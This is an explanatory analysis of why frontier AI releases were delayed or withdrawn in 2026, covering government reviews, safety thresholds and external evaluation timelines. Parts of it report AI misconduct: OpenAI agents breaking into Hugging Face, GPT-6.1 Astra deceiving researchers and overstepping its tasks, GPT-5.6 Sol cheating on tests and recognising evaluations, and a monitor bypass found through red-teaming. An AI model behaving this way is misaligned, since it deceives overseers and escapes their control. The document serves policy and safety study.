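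During the year without enforcement, the Act's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data did little to hold back releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with descriptions far less detailed than the official template requires, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. On the day enforcement began, AIAL, a Dublin research group that studies AI accountability, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that many of the existing summaries were also incomplete. For example, most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but didn't say which version.

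Companies evidently launched models before finishing this paperwork. That could change now that the Commission can impose fines. The GovAI researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). But their data end in May 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar count for the months since August.

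A few months of releases wouldn't settle the question. If each release has an 11% chance of arriving late in the EU, as in GovAI's data, there is a 31% chance that ten in a row all arrive on time. The chance of an unbroken run wouldn't fall below 5% until 26 releases had arrived on time, and it would take more if several releases depend on the same decision. Delays would be more informative, particularly if they affected several companies and came with a specific reason related to the Act.

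Other rules are changing too. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported that the European Parliament is considering amendments that would make it easier to use personal data for AI, and that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules. If the gaps between countries' release dates widen or narrow in 2027, it may be hard to tell which law caused the change.

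### Delays before the first release

GovAI measures every delay from the American release date, so its figures can't include delays to the American release itself. They also miss any delay to a launch that happens worldwide on the same day, whether an American review or European legal work caused it.

European rules can delay a model only in Europe or worldwide, depending partly on which stage of development they affect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that companies can cheaply maintain two versions if compliance means switching off a feature. If it means changing the training data and perhaps retraining, a second version costs much more, and the company is more likely to sell the compliant version everywhere. Comparing release dates between regions is therefore likely to miss delays caused by some of the most demanding requirements. However, the GovAI study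 suggests that when the problem is training data, companies often release the model elsewhere and leave Europe out.

A delay in the United States can make Europe look faster. Suppose a model is ready for Americans on day 45, and the European legal work will finish on day 60. Without an American review, Europeans get the model 15 days after Americans. If an American review lasts until day 75 and the company waits for it in both markets, everyone gets the model on day 75. The gap disappears, even though the European legal work takes just as long and Europeans get the model 15 days later than they would have without the review. Longer American testing before release could therefore keep regional gaps small whatever happens to European law.

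Regional gaps are good evidence about local rules and preparation, since the first release shows that the model was ready. They can reveal a review required before release only if the company launches elsewhere during that review. Bit Wise suggested that some Chinese companies might sell abroad while waiting for their filing at home. The number of days between the two launches would then be the longest that the Chinese filing could have delayed a product that was ready for users elsewhere.

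## Five cases of American models held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models in 2026, and Anthropic had to withdraw two it had already released. These decisions applied in every country, so there was no earlier release abroad to show when a model was ready. The remaining evidence is dates, company posts, government statements, and press reports that often rely on unnamed sources.

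### GPT-5.6: 13 days between preview and launch

Sol was the most powerful of GPT-5.6's three versions. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

- 24 June: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
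- 25 June: The press reports that the government has asked for a limited release. In a memo, Altman tells employees he hopes for a wide release a "couple of weeks later".
- 26 June: About 20 companies get access.
- 7 July: A source tells Axios that the government has cleared a broad launch. OpenAI announces the date that night.
- 9 July: OpenAI releases the model to the public.

The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source said the request was made because GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to Anthropic's Mythos, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

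The White House denies that it approved anything. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes an official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and reports the official's claim that companies alone decide when to release. But Techopedia relayed a report that Lutnick had warned Altman against a public release without prior approval. The official is probably right about the law, since Executive Order 14409 creates no permit. The government could still have delayed the launch, because a company can wait for an approval it doesn't legally need. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

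OpenAI also had its own testing to finish. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks against the model's safeguards, and that people would attack them for two more weeks before launch. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, a day after the actual launch. The government's testing centre, CAISI, was testing the model in the same period, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

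How much the request delayed the launch depends on why OpenAI planned those two weeks. If it would have run the tests before any public launch, the model wasn't ready until about 9 July and the request caused no extra delay. In that case, either the government's testing or OpenAI's own would alone have held up the launch until 7 July, so about 11 of the 13 days were concurrent delay. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, and continued testing before launch only because it had to wait anyway, the request caused all 13 days of delay.

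OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports both readings. OpenAI attributes the limited preview to the government's request and complains that such a process "keeps the best tools from users". But it also gives its own uncertainty about the model's capabilities as a reason for a phased release, and it wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

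The checklist for attributing a delay therefore gives a range of 0 to 13 days for the public launch, with possible concurrent delay. The request probably delayed the launch by at least a few days. By 26 June OpenAI had published prices and a preliminary system card, and had found that the model fell below the strictest threshold in its own safety rules. OpenAI would also have had less reason to complain if it had needed another two weeks anyway.

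A launch plan written before 24 June could show how long the government's request delayed the public launch. The delay was little or nothing if the plan already included two weeks of human testing between a preview and the public launch, but nearly two weeks if it set the public launch for 26 June. Altman's memo doesn't help much, because he wrote it after the request.

The month of government previews before 26 June could also have delayed the first release. But OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" strengthening its safeguards before the preview, and if that work overlapped with the government's early access, the access may have caused no delay.

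### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government directive, based on export-control law, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply.

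Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers regained access to Fable on 1 July after 19 days without it.

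The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process with clear rules.

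This was a withdrawal rather than a delayed release, and nobody disputes that the government caused it. It is less clear what determined the date of Fable's return. Anthropic retrained the classifier, a program that screens for misuse, and Techopedia reported that CAISI verified it stopped the bypass in more than 99% of attempts. The 19 days include negotiation, repair and checking, and nobody has published when Anthropic finished the new classifier. If it finished on 20 June, the government took ten days to lift the controls, but if it finished on 29 June, the repair took up most of the time.

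Much of the repair time was probably requirement time. Anthropic thought the bypass too minor to justify a recall, so it would presumably have kept Fable on sale while improving the classifier. The order required it to finish that work before Fable could return. The repair also made Fable less useful at first, because Anthropic diverted some routine coding requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The withdrawal shows the limits of a review before release, though it is little evidence of how long one takes. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. They found no "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower ones probably existed, and three days after launch the government acted on one of these.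 A longer review might have found it, but a public release exposes a model to far more people than any review does, so some flaws will probably always be found afterwards.

The risk of a withdrawal also affects whether a developer waits for the government. Suppose that launching immediately saves 13 days, as it might have with GPT-5.6, but risks a 19-day withdrawal. Counting only days, waiting is better if the chance of a withdrawal is above about 68%. But a withdrawal also breaks products that customers have built on the model, so a cautious company might wait even if the chance were much lower. A government can therefore delay releases without requiring a review, if developers believe it might pull a model later.

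### GPT-6 Astra: three kinds of pause

OpenAI paused several kinds of work on Astra in the summer of 2026, and press accounts often treated the pauses as one slowdown. The first came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks while it secured the computers it uses to train and test models.

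On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI told the White House that it also planned to delay the release.

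| What OpenAI paused | Dates | Possible effect on the September release |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning (training by reward), including some of Astra's | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Up to two weeks, if the rest of the work had to wait for it |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Probably none, because the run was for later versions of Astra |
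| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August | Some, if it included tests that OpenAI needed before release |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until 3 September | Unknown, because OpenAI never published its original date |

The delay is the time from OpenAI's original planned launch date to the release, not the 27 days from the announcement to the release. If the planned date was 25 August, the delay was nine days, and if it was 10 August, the delay was 24. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions great cost and delays to research but does not give the length of the release delay.

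A threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy caused this delay. The policy, called the Preparedness Framework and first published in December 2023, links the results of capability tests to the protection a model needs. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems by itself. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. At the Critical level, the framework requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

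Such a threshold can suddenly delay a release, because the developer may not know which level a model has reached until late in its training. OpenAI got the decisive results over a few days in early August. It could have built Critical-level safeguards in advance for every model, but that would have been wasteful if most models never needed them.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical and judged its new safeguards sufficient, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. The delay continued for Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which remained limited to a small group of testers.

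The government did not claim to have held up the model. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The release therefore looks developer-limited, with moderate confidence. The main doubt concerns the tests of Astra that OpenAI had promised to let government agencies run, because neither side has said when they began or ended. If the tests began on 7 August, OpenAI released Astra before a full 30-day window would have ended on 6 September. But if they ended on 2 September and OpenAI had its safeguards ready a week earlier, the release was regulator-limited.

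### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled after internal tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

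Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up at an obstacle. But it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also ignore limits it should respect. OpenAI said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend.

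OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under a different standard from the one that delayed GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was too capable for its existing safeguards, so OpenAI could fix the problem by building better ones. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace, which meant OpenAI had to change the model itself. Canceling a release is also easier for a company that released the previous version only weeks earlier, because customers can keep using that version.

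Of the five cases, this is the most clearly developer-limited. OpenAI gave a specific and embarrassing reason, and neither side has mentioned a government review. The verdict would change if officials had made a request before 28 September or if government test results had prompted the decision. If OpenAI had already decided to skip the model for commercial reasons, the case would still be developer-limited, but safety would be a less convincing explanation.

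The cancellation cannot be measured as a delay in days, because GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. Records of completed reviews omit abandoned products like this one, although in this case the developer's own tests led it to abandon the model.

### Anthropic: two delays in one announcement

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a six-week delay that many reports described as a delayed release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in fact described separate decisions about different models. The six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that does not yet exist. A passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced says the company moved the start "from November to January" to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. (The weights are the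 numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop quoted both passages but applied the six weeks to the release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) correctly applied them to training. Amodei did not name the postponed models or say when they would come out.

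A six-week delay in pretraining could delay the model's release by less than six weeks. If the security work done in the meantime saves a month of work after training, the release will slip by only about two weeks. It could also slip by more, because the teams that build Anthropic's models are losing staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from those teams to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

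Amodei said the delay did not follow any safety or security incident, and that Anthropic chose it to meet a higher standard. Anthropic may have had other motives. It had listed its shares on 19 November, the same day that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition of critics had declared days earlier that it was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported similar worries inside both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so the delay may have cost its owners less than Amodei suggested when he called the sacrifice "very substantial".

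Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend. The rumours are a weak explanation for the training delay, because Anthropic had been due to start pretraining in November, so its decision to wait probably came before them.

Both delays look like the developer's own decisions, but the evidence is stronger for the training delay, which has a stated reason, an approximate start date and no sign of a review. For the postponed launches, only the reason is known. To reach a firmer verdict on them, an analyst would need the models' names, their original launch dates and any correspondence with officials about them. If CAISI was testing one of the models while Anthropic was improving its classifiers, that delay could be concurrent.

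### Government influence on the companies' own delays

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed models all seem to have been held back by their developers. But officials can also affect a release date by changing what a developer considers safe enough to launch, and that influence doesn't show up in the dates of a review.

Such influence is easiest to suspect with GPT-6 Astra. The same week OpenAI announced its pause, the administration briefed selected companies on its new review framework, according to Axios. The companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would conduct it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, noted that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company expecting a review of unknown length might well decide to strengthen its safeguards first.

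OpenAI's policy on critical capabilities was more than two years old when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, so OpenAI would have had to respond to the August test results even if the government had shown no interest. However, OpenAI said some of its new measures went beyond the existing framework. The Hugging Face incident is enough to explain the additional measures, but OpenAI may also have wanted to show officials that it could control its models.

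If OpenAI had wanted to please President Trump, releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have been the more obvious choice. Trump had opposed slowing AI development, and he and House Speaker Mike Johnson were due to meet AI executives the day after news of the cancellation came out. A lawsuit also accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that is true, pressure from competitors' plans might explain a delay better than pressure from officials, but a specific test failure better explains this cancellation.

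The government took Fable off the market in June because of a classifier bypass, and it returned with a retrained classifier. When Anthropic later postponed launches until its classifiers improved, it may have been applying its own standard, avoiding another withdrawal, or both. Comparing its launch requirements from before and after 12 June would help show which. If Anthropic had already planned the stricter standard in May, the June order probably mattered little.

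Amodei also had a policy goal. His essay proposes laws that would let the government block training or release if a company's safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities. It also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Announcing costly restraint makes it easier for Anthropic to ask the government to impose similar rules on competitors. This is an attempt to influence the government, but no reviewer caused the resulting delay.

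Company standards can also become looser. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. When Anthropic slowed some of its work in early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. This unpredictability also makes delays harder to attribute, because it is hard to establish afterwards whether a model was ready under a standard that the company can change.

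In all three cases, a shorter government review would probably not have changed the release date. If officials influenced these delays, they did so by raising the standard for readiness. Clearer rules about when the government might withdraw a model would reduce that kind of delay more than faster CAISI reviews would.

### Chip shortages and disappointing models

These five cases probably make safety and government look like more common causes of delay than they are. Companies can present a safety delay as responsible, but they have little reason to disclose a model that performs poorly. Investors also dislike hearing that a product is late because the company has too few chips.

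The clearest sign of a chip shortage in 2026 was OpenAI's plan to limit access to a faster version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned to offer Sol in July on very fast hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, at up to 750 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, but said that only selected customers would get this version while it expanded capacity. The shortage didn't delay the main release, since customers waiting for the faster version could still use the ordinary one after 9 July. A lack of computing capacity also delayed some of the European releases that GovAI counted as late.

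A single delay can also involve both chips and safety. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of internal training and tests needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A job that needed 1,000 chips without the monitoring would need about 1,200 with it. A developer that doesn't have the extra 200 must run less work, wait for more chips or reduce the monitoring. Outsiders could attribute the resulting delay to either caution or a chip shortage.

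Weak performance is even harder to document. GPT-6.1 Astra partly fits because it behaved worse than its predecessor, but OpenAI considered it an improvement in other respects. Anthropic's August risk report also covered an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi (2026) suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic might have built it for internal work or considered it too dangerous to release. Without a planned launch date or a stated reason, it is unclear why Model 2 was unreleased, or whether Anthropic delayed it at all.

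### The cases compared

The table separates Anthropic's training delay from its postponed launches, because the evidence for each is different.

| Case | What happened | Verdict | Days due to the government | Evidence that could change or refine the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Preview on 26 June, public launch on 9 July | Possible concurrent delay | 0 to 13 | OpenAI's launch plan from before 24 June |
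| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both offline from 12 June; Mythos partly back on 26 June, Fable on 1 July | Withdrawal by government order, not a delayed release | Up to 19 for Fable, including repair | The date Anthropic finished the new classifier |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI delayed the release in August and launched on 3 September | Developer-limited, moderate confidence | None known | Start and end dates of the government's tests |
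| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October | Developer-limited, high confidence | None known | A request or test result from officials before 28 September |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining moved from November to January | Developer's decision; effect on release unknown | None known | Evidence that officials asked for the delay |
| Anthropic's postponed launches | Release on hold until classifiers improve; dates unpublished | Probably developer-limited, low confidence | Unknown | Model names, planned dates and contacts with officials |

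## How long it takes to test a frontier model

No one has published when the government's tests of GPT-6 Astra began and ended, which makes it harder to tell what delayed the model. Developers and outside evaluators have published such dates for some other models, and most of the reported testing periods lasted between three working days and three weeks. A short period doesn't prove that the evaluators had enough time, because a developer can choose a period that suits its launch date.

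### From first access to final report

An outside evaluation begins with a confidentiality agreement and access to the model, usually remotely through the developer's programming interface. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and a guide to running it in OpenAI's coding software. Work inside a developer's offices takes longer to arrange because the company may have to vet the evaluators, prepare laptops and supervise them. Hiring more evaluators doesn't speed this up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contract templates so that the two sides don't have to draft each agreement from scratch.

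Next the evaluator adapts its tests. A test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy for a new one, and some tests contain faults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped one internal test that was becoming too easy and another that included problems no model could solve under the test conditions. Extra staff speed up this work only up to a point. Engineers can repair separate tests at the same time, but a fault often appears only in a trial run, and the repair then needs another trial run.

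The evaluator also has to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task because it had a poor prompt or lacked a tool, and a more patient criminal might get it to succeed. Evaluators therefore vary the prompts, tools and computing time, and sometimes train the model further. More staff can try more ideas at once, but nobody can be sure that the team has found the best one, so elicitation has no natural end and tends to take whatever time is left.

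More computing power shortens the running of tests more than any other step. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 869 exercises in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to six hours for each. If each took the full six hours, running them one after another would take 217 days, running a hundred at a time would take just over two days, and running them all at once would take six hours. More computers can't reduce the total below the length of the longest task, and some tests need other equipment. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware, ran slightly different numbers of challenges on different models because it had a limited supply of devices.

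Microsoft had more than 70 experts red-team GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A large team can test for biology, hacking and fraud risks at the same time, but it helps less with a single safeguard that is hard to break, because each attack builds on what the last one revealed.

The way evaluators analyze a test can greatly change its result. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of the three reliable. More computing power would have produced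 more attempts, but someone would still have had to find the cheating and decide how to treat it.

The written report comes last and can take longer than the tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four weeks of work with four developers, and METR published it on 19 May, about nine weeks after the work ended. Developers usually want to read a report before it is published. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A release needn't wait for the report or the developer's review if the evaluator shares its main findings early. METR gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch.

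Suppose set-up takes two days, adapting the tests five, running them six and analysis three, with six days of red-teaming alongside the runs. The evaluation then takes 16 days. Doubling the computing power alone saves no time, because the red-teaming still takes six days. Doubling the red team as well saves at most three days. Doing the set-up and adapting the tests beforehand on an older model, if the evaluator could, would save up to seven days.

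### Reported access periods

The table gives the testing periods that developers and evaluators reported for models released in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Most come from miclchen, a blogger who used an AI model to search system cards and evaluators' reports but checked only some of the results by hand, so a few details may be wrong. SecureBio is a group that tests for biological risks. A dash means these sources don't cover the point.

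| Model | Evaluator | Time reported | Version tested | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | About a week | — | — |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | — |
| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Early and near-final versions of o3 | "Only three weeks" of work |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | Access for four weeks, work for three | First checkpoint on 10 July; later ones unclear | Didn't assess alignment or misuse |
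| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week | Early snapshot (UK institute) | "Fairly short notice" (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November; later ones unclear | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK institute | 8 days | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | — | At least 2–3 days were red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | UK institute | 3 working days | — | — |
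| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | — | Final checkpoint | No reliable estimate of task length |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK institute | — | Early access; version unclear | Test networks simpler than real ones |

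OpenAI described the versions of o3 in its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and its description covers outside assessors in general. METR itself reported the four weeks of access to GPT-5.

The periods aren't all comparable, because some count days of access and others count days of work. An evaluator with a week's access may have spent half of it on another model. Developers don't say how long most outside tests lasted, and developers that gave testers very little time have the least reason to publish it.

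Even so, these periods are short compared with the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. If Anthropic had finished everything else and waited only for the British institute's tests of Opus 4.6, the testing would have delayed the release by about three working days at most. CAISI's week-long windows suggest that it can report something useful in much less than 30 days, but a week may not be enough for the classified cyber tests that the order created, about which outsiders know very little.

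### What evaluators could not do

Apollo is the clearest case of an evaluator running out of time. It received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time" to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had a similar problem when they worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because drafts of their report left questions open. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

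More time wouldn't have removed every limit. In the same investigation, the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, and says such testing can't establish whether a model has merely learned to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitors, because that requires deep access to internal systems. The British institute found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the same model, but warned that it had covered few scenarios and that the model sometimes showed awareness of being tested. A longer review could cover more scenarios, but it would help less with a model that recognises tests.

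### The EU's 20 business days

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) promise evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most serious risks and test methods. The promise covers independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff, and developers also promise model access, computing, engineering help and adequate staffing. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

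Of the periods in the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 clearly reached twenty business days, or four weeks, and METR spent about three of those weeks on the evaluation. The British institute had less than a sixth of the four weeks for Opus 4.6. A short period isn't necessarily a breach, because some of the tests predate the code, which appeared in July 2025, and the code's figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum.

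The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is no more dangerous than an existing safe one, which the developer has to support with quick benchmarks and other evidence. This will rarely apply to a company's most capable model yet. The second is when the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that starts searching only after its model is finished could need eight weeks, four to search and four to test. If it searches during training and gives evaluators a usable version four weeks before it is ready to launch, the rule might not delay the release at all.

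### Testing a model that is still changing

Evaluators who start early have to test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development. If the developer then trains the model further, the results may overstate or understate its risks. For example, the model could learn to refuse dangerous requests it answered during testing, or to complete software tasks it failed. It is also harder to tell which finished tests are affected by such a change than by a change to an aircraft.

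The review's starting date is also unclear when the checkpoint changes during testing. Suppose an evaluator receives one checkpoint on day 10, another on day 20 and the final one on day 30, and finishes on day 34. The review took 24 days counted from the first checkpoint, but only four counted from the last. A system card that reports just one of these figures is misleading, because the developer would have waited only four days if everything else was ready on day 30, but the evaluator probably could not have finished in four days without the earlier work.

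Testing the final version has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also describe a risk that scheming becomes visible partway through training but is later hidden because the model stops writing its reasoning openly, so someone who tested only the final version would miss it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that final-version tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

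It is probably best to do most of the testing on early versions of the model and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. How long the repeat tests take depends on how much the model has changed, which developers rarely publish.

### Staff and money

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, made up of its $10 million allocation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, though it may spend that over several years.

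CAISI had problems besides funding in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. But NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the restriction may not cover foreign models, may have started after that assessment, or may have ended. CAISI's cyber team, which works on the subject the executive order covers, was not hiring when NIST last described it.

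These facts make a queue at CAISI plausible, but nobody has published evidence of one. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have done less testing, or its results may just have stayed secret.

A bigger staff at CAISI also wouldn't shorten delays after the tests, when senior officials are still debating the decision. Transformer described CAISI as peripheral to the decisions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, which involved the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and others.

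### American tests before British ones

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American tests were over. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly, citing Politico. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release a few months earlier, but OpenAI had been showing that model to the US government for about a month, so the Americans may have tested it first too.

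The developers launched their September models without waiting for the British institute, so the request reduced testing rather than delaying the releases. The institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol by running simulated attacks on company networks, looking for sabotage of safety research and checking whether monitors could catch misbehaviour. The model completed a 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. CAISI may run similar tests, but it doesn't have to publish them.

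The evidence for the October reversal also comes from press reports. The Straits Times reported that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented on the Telegraph's account. Each company still decides whether to give the institute early access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company can start before a model is finished. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access.

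OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December, in which its staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

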